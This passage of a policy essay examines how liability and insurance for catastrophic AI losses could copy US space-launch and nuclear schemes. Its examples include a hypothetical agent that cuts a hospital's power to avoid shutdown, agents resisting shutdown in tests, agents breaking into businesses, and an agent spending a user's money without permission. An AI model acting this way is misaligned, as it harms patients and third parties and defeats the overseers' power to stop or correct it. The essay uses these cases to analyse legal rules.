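Insurers have to estimate the same losses, but so far they have committed very little money based on their estimates. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk falls under general policies that neither include nor exclude AI, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times. The industry calls this silent cover. Insurers have mostly not priced the AI risk in these policies, so the premiums are poor evidence of its size.

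Some insurers are now removing this cover. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that the broadest removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from general liability policies. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from anyone's use of AI. AIG and Chubb can choose to use the standard exclusions, although AIG said it adopts the office's forms automatically.

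Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to insurers that AI exclusions would increase uncertainty and disputes. The objection is unsurprising because Marsh represents the companies that buy insurance, but it has a legal basis. Courts interpret ambiguous exclusions against the insurer, and some definitions of AI are broad enough to include predictive text.

Dedicated AI insurance policies have low limits. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, a tenth of the maximum third-party cover that a launch licensee can be required to buy. The chief executive of Testudo, an AI insurer, said the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in stressing the shortage, but Trout and colleagues also put current limits in the tens of millions of dollars, and report that insurers exclude large-scale outages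 at model providers.

That exclusion makes sense for an insurer. Leung and colleagues compared their 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identified dependence on a few models as the only new obstacle. Insurance works best when losses are independent and the largest possible loss is limited, but a fault in a widely used model could cause many policyholders to file claims at once. Their comparison relies mostly on insurers' public descriptions, so the actual contracts may cover less than it suggests.

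An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fall under the victim's cyber policy. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that typical policies cover unauthorised access by either a person or a program. The operator's own cyber policy, however, may not cover an attack on somebody else, and its professional liability policy generally requires a wrongful act by the operator. If an agent causes harm and nobody can identify a human mistake, the operator may have no cover. MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their policy wording, according to Reuters.

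The shortage of insurance would undermine a requirement copied from the launch rules, because those rules never make a licensee buy more coverage than the market offers at reasonable cost. An AI operator with a calculated maximum probable loss of $10 billion might have to insure only $50 million, or a few hundred million if several insurers shared the risk. For now, the calculation would have little effect on how much insurance an operator had to buy, but it would show how much of the potential harm was uninsured.

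### Whether a rough figure is worth having

The maximum probable loss figure for launches was rough too, especially before the FAA began simulating accidents. Licensees still had to carry insurance, and third parties would have been worse off if the government had waited for a better model.

The history of nuclear insurance is somewhat encouraging. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers were rating nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite having very little data. They attribute this partly to on-site inspections and dedicated engineers. AI is harder to assess, because there are far more AI agents than reactors and they change much faster. But the nuclear example suggests that an insurer can learn a lot by examining a system before it fails. Insurers already base many AI policies on simulated tests, which act as an outside audit. Murray and colleagues add that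 publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree.

However, an official figure could persuade investors and the public that larger losses are too unlikely to matter. The launch rules also limit expected casualties, which restricts how much harm can lie beyond the threshold, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Operators would supply most of the inputs and would save money by understating the danger. If every operator used the same method, its errors would affect all of their estimates.

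These objections apply mainly to the probability. A regulator could require insurance against a specific scenario without claiming to know how likely it is. For example, if agents broke into 2,000 outside businesses and each business spent $250,000 on recovery, the loss would be $500 million. The regulator could publish its reasons for choosing the scenario and revise the scenario when an operator released a more capable model or gave its agents new powers.

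Like the FAA's old method, this would rely on a single accident that might understate the losses. The regulator could reduce this problem by considering several scenarios and requiring insurance for the most expensive. Choosing the scenarios would still be a matter of judgement, but the operator could not claim that losses had a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding the insured amount.

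## Dividing losses between an AGI operator, its insurers and the state

Researchers have published several plans for splitting the cost of an AI catastrophe between the company responsible, its insurers and the government. Most copy the rules for nuclear power plants, and no one appears to have fully adapted the launch rules to AI. In both industries an insurer pays first. After that, the federal government may pay for a launch accident, while reactor owners jointly pay for a nuclear one.

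### Who has proposed what

*Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the three launch tiers alongside the insurance rules for reactors, airlines and anti-terrorism technology. It presents them as possible models for AI but does not explain how any of them would apply. *Making AI Labs Accountable*, an application on Manifund for $28,000 of research funding, calls commercial space law the closest match to AI. The applicant, a lawyer, argues that companies in both fields operate without clear national jurisdiction and endanger people who have no say in their decisions. The application proposes a report but does not include a design for applying space law's approach to AI.

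The comparison with space launch is limited because an AI scheme would have to create a legal basis that already existed for the launch rules. Every American launch has a licence and a known launch company, and the Liability Convention identifies the states that owe compensation for damage abroad. No comparable treaty makes a government pay for damage by an AI model that one of its companies released.

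Cristian Trout has made the most detailed proposals. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the developers of the most advanced models liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove fault, but they could sue only the developer. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance. For losses that no insurer would cover, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) adds a government scheme that developers pay to join. Both papers use nuclear power as their precedent, and neither mentions launches. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, also follows the nuclear model.

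The survey gives figures for the nuclear scheme under the Price-Anderson Act. Each plant site had $450 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more, the reactor companies had to contribute up to about $131 million for each of their reactors, and 95 reactors made that about $12.45 billion. They could owe another 5 percent on top, after which Congress would decide how to raise the rest. (Trout and colleagues put the two layers at roughly $500 million and $13 billion in 2026.)

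Washington has barely begun to debate who should pay for losses caused by AI. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A week earlier, a House Democrat had circulated a draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The Hindustan Times reported that some industry officials want a federal backstop for their liability. Congress had still not passed a federal AI law by mid-October.

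### How much to insure, and who decides

A launch licensee insures the maximum probable loss, up to $500 million or whatever the market offers at reasonable cost. For AI, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests requiring at least $2 billion in coverage, only from the few frontier developers and only for named catastrophes. Under this proposal, insurers could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. He argues against requiring many companies to carry around $100 million in coverage for every kind of claim. Under that requirement, insurers would probably compete for the routine business and exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them.

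Probably no one would sell $2 billion of this cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars, at a premium of 6 to 10 percent of the amount insured. Launch companies paid 1 percent or less in 2012. At 8 percent, $300 million of cover would cost $24 million. He thinks the market would probably fail if the requirement went much past $500 million.

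When insurance is scarce, the launch rule lowers the amount required. Trout would instead use the shortage to push AI companies into forming a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government could threaten to make existing insurers offer the cover jointly. His approach is better suited to a permanent shortage, because under the launch rule an AGI operator could satisfy the law with a tiny policy for decades.

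Investors might supply some of the money. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds for AI, which regulators could make a condition of a licence. Investors would put money into a separate company, collect a high yearly return and lose the money if a specified AI disaster happened. With an expected loss of 2 percent a year and an extra charge of four to six times that for uncertainty, the developer would pay

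2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the investors' money each year.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, together they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most a quarter of what Trout would require from a single developer. Reti runs a company that measures AI risk, so he would gain from such a market, but he presents both the 2 percent and the $10 million as guesses.

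A launch licensee can also deposit its own money instead of buying a policy. A large AI company could similarly use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, but Trout would ban captives for the required cover. A captive with enough cash would pay victims as well as any other insurer, but he objects that nobody outside the company would check its judgement of the risk. He thinks this check is worth its cost because he expects the most successful developers to be those that underestimate the danger most.

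If a contractor runs a government project, the government would probably pay the insurance premium through the contract price. Outside insurers might also be unable to inspect a secret system. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests with insurers, which would help. If insurers still could not price the risk sensibly, the government would do better to carry the first tier itself and make the contractor pay a fixed share of any loss out of its fee.

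The FAA calculates the maximum probable loss for a launch. For AGI, Trout would have a government agency survey experts, including the developers, about the chance of each disaster. The agency would pay them under a rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If respondents predict that 10 percent of the group will put the chance of a disaster above 1 in 1,000, and 25 percent do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. Respondents can expect to earn the most by answering honestly only if they expect most others to do so, so independent experts would have to outnumber developers. The agency could also ignore a developer's own answers when it set that developer's fee.

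An advantage of this rule is that nobody needs to know the true risk to apply it, but for the same reason it doesn't protect against a mistake that the experts share. It would be a reasonable way to set a fee, but a poor basis for telling the public that the chance of larger losses is 1 in 10 million. On a government project, the agency that ordered the system should not also estimate the system's risk, because a high estimate could delay the agency's own work.

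### What the government promises

A launch company pays nothing for the second tier, and the government's promise to cover those losses depends on a vote after the accident. Trout and colleagues prefer a commitment in advance, partly because the government can then charge for it. The nuclear scheme charged for its commitment and earned the government a modest profit. But the fee was a fixed rate multiplied by each plant's maximum power output, so a careful owner paid as much as a careless owner of a plant with the same output. Trout would instead charge for each AI training run, based on its estimated risk and the computing power used.

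A private AGI company that paid such a fee would expect the government to pay automatically. Under the Anti-Deficiency Act, Congress would have to authorise this beforehand. A government contractor has an even better case for automatic payment, because the government decides what the contractor builds and when to switch it on. The law that lets agencies indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous defence work might already cover a military AGI project.

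The government could also protect a contractor by restricting victims' claims, rather than by adding money to pay them as the launch tier does. Under the SAFETY Act, which the survey describes, the Department of Homeland Security can limit the liability of a company selling anti-terrorism technology to the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. For some products, the seller can invoke a defence for government contractors that may remove its liability altogether.

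The launch cap limits what the government pays, currently to about $4 billion, and the company still owes everything above it. Trout's proposed cap for AI would instead limit what the developer owes. He would set it well above what the developer could be expected to pay, but thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He also doubts that a cap much higher than, say, $200 billion would make developers take more care against rare disasters, and expects that they would scale back their activity instead. Suppose the cap were $200 billion and an AI disaster caused $300 billion of claims. Under the launch rule, the developer would go bankrupt owing nearly all of it. Under Trout's rule, it would probably go bankrupt too, and victims would have no claim against it for the last $100 billion.

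Trout and colleagues mention spreading whatever the liable company cannot pay across the AI industry. If a contractor set up a separate company for one government project, that company might own almost nothing, so the rules would need a guarantee from its parent or from the government. No arrangement works for the very worst cases because, as Trout points out, even a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe.

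The launch tier expires in September 2028 unless Congress renews it, though it will still cover licences applied for by then. Trout also wants AI cover to have an expiry date, or a rule that moves more of the risk to companies as they become able to carry it. An expiry date is harder to apply to AI because a launch ends within weeks, while a model may run for years. If cover continued for old models but not for new ones, a company might keep an old model in service to stay covered, even when its replacement was safer. Renewing the cover for each year of operation would be better. A contractor's cover would also have to outlast its contract if the government kept using the system.

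### Safety conditions

The FAA licenses a launch only if the danger to the public is within its limits, so the government shares the risk only of launches it has approved. The United States has no such licence for AI models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had pitched Congress a draft bill under which a judge could halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Independent evaluators would test the models, but a company could release one without the prior approval that a rocket launch needs, unless the government persuaded a court to stop it.

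Other proposals offer legal protection under weaker conditions. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would shield developers from some suits over disasters, including those that kill or seriously injure 100 people. The developer would have to show that it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and that it had published safety reports. These conditions are much easier to meet than those for a launch licence, because a company can publish a safety report about a dangerous model.

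*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting certified developers only from tort claims over what users do with their models. The protection could weaken or end above a set threshold. In a milder version, courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

If the government promises billions of dollars, it should ask at least as much of an AGI operator as it asks of launch companies. Trout and colleagues list security requirements and disclosure among the possible conditions. On a government project, officials could write these into the contract and inspect the system without any new law. But the same officials may be in a hurry to use the system, which is a weakness of this approach.

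### Stolen money and deleted data

The launch insurance rules in the Code of Federal Regulations cover only bodily injury, which includes disease and mental injury, and damage to tangible property. Applied to an AGI operator, the same rules would cover illness from an engineered virus and might cover a user's psychosis caused by a chatbot, but they would not cover money missing from a bank account.

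Many AI losses so far have been purely financial, with no injury or physical damage. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes a claim for more than $110 million against Google by Wolf River Electric, a solar company. Wolf River says that Google's AI search summaries invented a lawsuit against it and that customers cancelled their contracts. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million when staff approved a transfer during a video call with AI-generated copies of their colleagues. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a much smaller loss, in which OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission.

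In the previous section's example, agents broke into 2,000 businesses, each of which spent $250,000 on recovery. Under the launch definitions, that $500 million in losses might include no covered claim. The insurer and the government would then owe nothing, and the operator would owe whatever ordinary liability law required, which could be very little because American courts often refuse damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss.

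An AI scheme would have to change the definition of a covered loss and make operators liable for the added losses. The definition could include stolen money, the cost of recovering data and business interruption, perhaps with a separate limit for each. Without limits, a single long outage could use up the fund before anyone with a physical injury reached court. Lost sales after a false search result are harder to verify and much less like a launch accident, so there is a good case for leaving them to ordinary lawsuits.

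### When the user is the victim

Launch participants waive most claims against one another, and the required insurance covers harm to outsiders. If Congress copied this arrangement for AI, it would have to decide whether users count as participants. A bank that runs its customer service on a rented model is fairly similar to a satellite owner, since it has lawyers and can negotiate the price, but a teenager using a chatbot at home is not. Reti and Weil mention seven families who sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. If the waiver applied to users, the users in such cases would have given up their claims when they accepted the terms of service.

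Space passengers are a closer match for individual users, and they do waive their claims. But passengers know that the rocket might explode, while most people who open a chatbot expect no danger.

The published proposals disagree about how freely contracts should be able to shift liability. The Institute for Law & AI (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, would give developers, users and the companies between them wide freedom to waive and allocate liability, except for harm to third parties, who had no chance to negotiate. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a state bill that would bar liability waivers and void contracts that make others cover a developer's losses.

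The institute's freedom of contract works for businesses, but the ban makes more sense for consumers. A launch-style scheme could limit the waivers to companies that build on or deploy the model and treat individual users as third parties. A hospital would then bear its own losses if its AI system failed, but its patients could still claim. The launch waiver also makes each company responsible for injuries to its own employees. In AI, a small firm would have to pay if a rented system injured one of its workers, even though the firm had no way to inspect the model.

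On a government AGI project, the users might be soldiers or civil servants. The launch rules count government workers as third parties and require the licensee's insurance to cover their injuries. That rule would be more appropriate for a private AGI company selling to the government than for a contractor whose system the government had specified and chosen to deploy.

### When the system acts deliberately

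The government does not pay for launch losses that result from willful misconduct. Because a rocket cannot form intentions, lawyers only have to consider whether a person acted willfully. With an AI agent, all the evidence of planning and deception may be in the system's own records, while every employee believed the system was behaving properly.

Suppose an agent disables a hospital's power supply because technicians there are about to shut the agent down. Injured patients claim $1 billion, and the operator has $500 million of insurance. If willful misconduct requires a human decision, the government could pay the other $500 million. If a court attributed the agent's act to the operator, as it might with an employee's, the operator would lose the federal cover and have to pay the rest itself. The cover would then be unavailable for the kind of accident that worries people most about AGI.

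The launch rules do not make clear whether an AI system could count as a company's agent. The waivers do not apply to willful misconduct by a company's "directors, officers, agents and employees". In law, an agent is normally a person or company acting for another, and the drafters were not thinking of software. A model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would bar a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI system "acted on its own" or seemed to have intentions. That rule would help victims establish liability, but it would not settle whether the developer's conduct had been willful.

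A drafter could avoid the problem by asking only what people at the company knew and did. This would work if managers had ordered the harm or hidden a test result, but it would be harder to apply if engineers had seen the agent resist shutdown in 3 of 100 tests and managers had released it anyway. Some courts might call that willful and others merely reckless. Congress could instead list the safety conditions whose breach ends the operator's protection, as the British launch rules do in part. It could also let the government pay the victims first and recover the money from the operator, so that victims would not lose compensation because of what the company had hidden.

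A contractor needs protection when officials order it to remove a safeguard. The launch rules already excuse a licensee from covering the government's own losses when they result from the government's willful misconduct. An AI contract should have a similar clause for third-party claims.

### A $20 billion loss under four arrangements

In a hypothetical example, an AGI operator's system causes injuries and physical damage that lead to $20 billion in successful claims. The operator has $500 million of insurance and can raise $5 billion before it goes bankrupt. Under the launch-style tiers, the government pays its full $4 billion. In the industry pool, five operators, including the liable one, each contribute up to $2 billion, and the liable operator still owes whatever remains.

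| Who pays (billions) | Launch-style tiers | Full federal indemnity | Uncapped liability | Industry pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $0.5 | $0.5 | $0.5 | $0.5 |
| Government | $4.0 | $19.5 | $0 | $0 |
| Other operators | $0 | $0 | $0 | $8.0 |
| Liable operator | $5.0 | $0 | $5.0 | $5.0 |
| Nobody (victims go unpaid) | $10.5 | $0 | $14.5 | $6.5 |
| Share of claims paid | 47.5% | 100% | 27.5% | 67.5% |

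If Congress refused to pay, victims would receive the same 27.5 percent under the launch-style tiers as under uncapped liability. The payout would also depend on the type of loss. If only $2 billion of the claims were physical and $18 billion financial, the insurer and the government would pay the physical claims in full. Victims with financial claims would share the operator's $5 billion and receive about 28 percent of what they claimed.

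**Launch-style tiers.** The best argument for partial liability is that it lets a company survive an accident it could not have insured against, at a known maximum cost to taxpayers. This is persuasive for a small operator but less so for a very large one. If the loss were $4 billion instead of $20 billion, the government would pay $3.5 billion and the operator nothing, although the operator could have afforded the whole amount. At $20 billion, the operator is ruined anyway. The federal money therefore weakens the operator's reason to prevent accidents it could afford to pay for, where the threat of having to pay can still affect its behavior.

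**Full federal indemnity** pays every victim. Trout and colleagues argue that a government cannot credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so it already carries much of this risk and may as well charge for it. But the operator in the table loses none of its own money, so only the fee and the safety conditions give it a reason to be careful. Full indemnity makes most sense for a contractor. If the operator were a project company with only $200 million of its own, the launch-style tiers would pay $4.7 billion, less than a quarter of the claims.

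Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes the economic case for **uncapped liability** in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). The price of a model leaves out the risk to everyone except the buyer and seller, and liability makes the company selling it take that risk into account. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), another model bill, would make developers pay for catastrophic harm whether or not they were at fault. Uncapped liability costs taxpayers nothing and doesn't require estimating the risk beforehand, but a company with $5 billion has little reason to care whether it causes $20 billion of harm or $200 billion.

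Weil's answer is to award extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose an agent's attack did $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion. A court could add

$100 billion ÷ 1,000 = $100 million.

The company would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. Trout doubts that courts could estimate such chances consistently and thinks the awards might be unconstitutional. The estimation problem is serious, but a regulator setting an insurance requirement would face it too.

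Companies in an industry pool must pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to monitor one another. Trout gives an example from nuclear power. When a power company did not heed warnings from the industry's own safety body, the body shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. AI companies understand one another's systems better than any insurer does, so they might monitor one another at least as well. Their incentives would depend heavily on how the pool charges its members. Trout expects the worst incentives from funds like the one for American oil spills, whose main income is a fixed tax on every barrel.

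The pool's other weakness is that it would have few members. To match the nuclear pool's $12.45 billion, five AI companies would each have to promise about $2.5 billion. Reti and Weil expect a major AI disaster to lower the value of AI companies generally, so the companies would have to pay when they were worth less. If two of the other four operators in the example could not pay, victims would receive $9.5 billion, the same as under the launch-style tiers.

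Congress could combine these arrangements by having the government pay last, roughly as the nuclear scheme does. In the $20 billion case, the insurer, the liable operator and the other four would together pay $13.5 billion, and the government would pay the remaining $6.5 billion. Victims would be fully compensated at a third of the public cost of full indemnity. In the $4 billion case, the government would pay nothing. For a large private AGI company, this order is better than the one Congress chose for rockets, because the company can afford the middle layer and the public may have to help pay for the top one.
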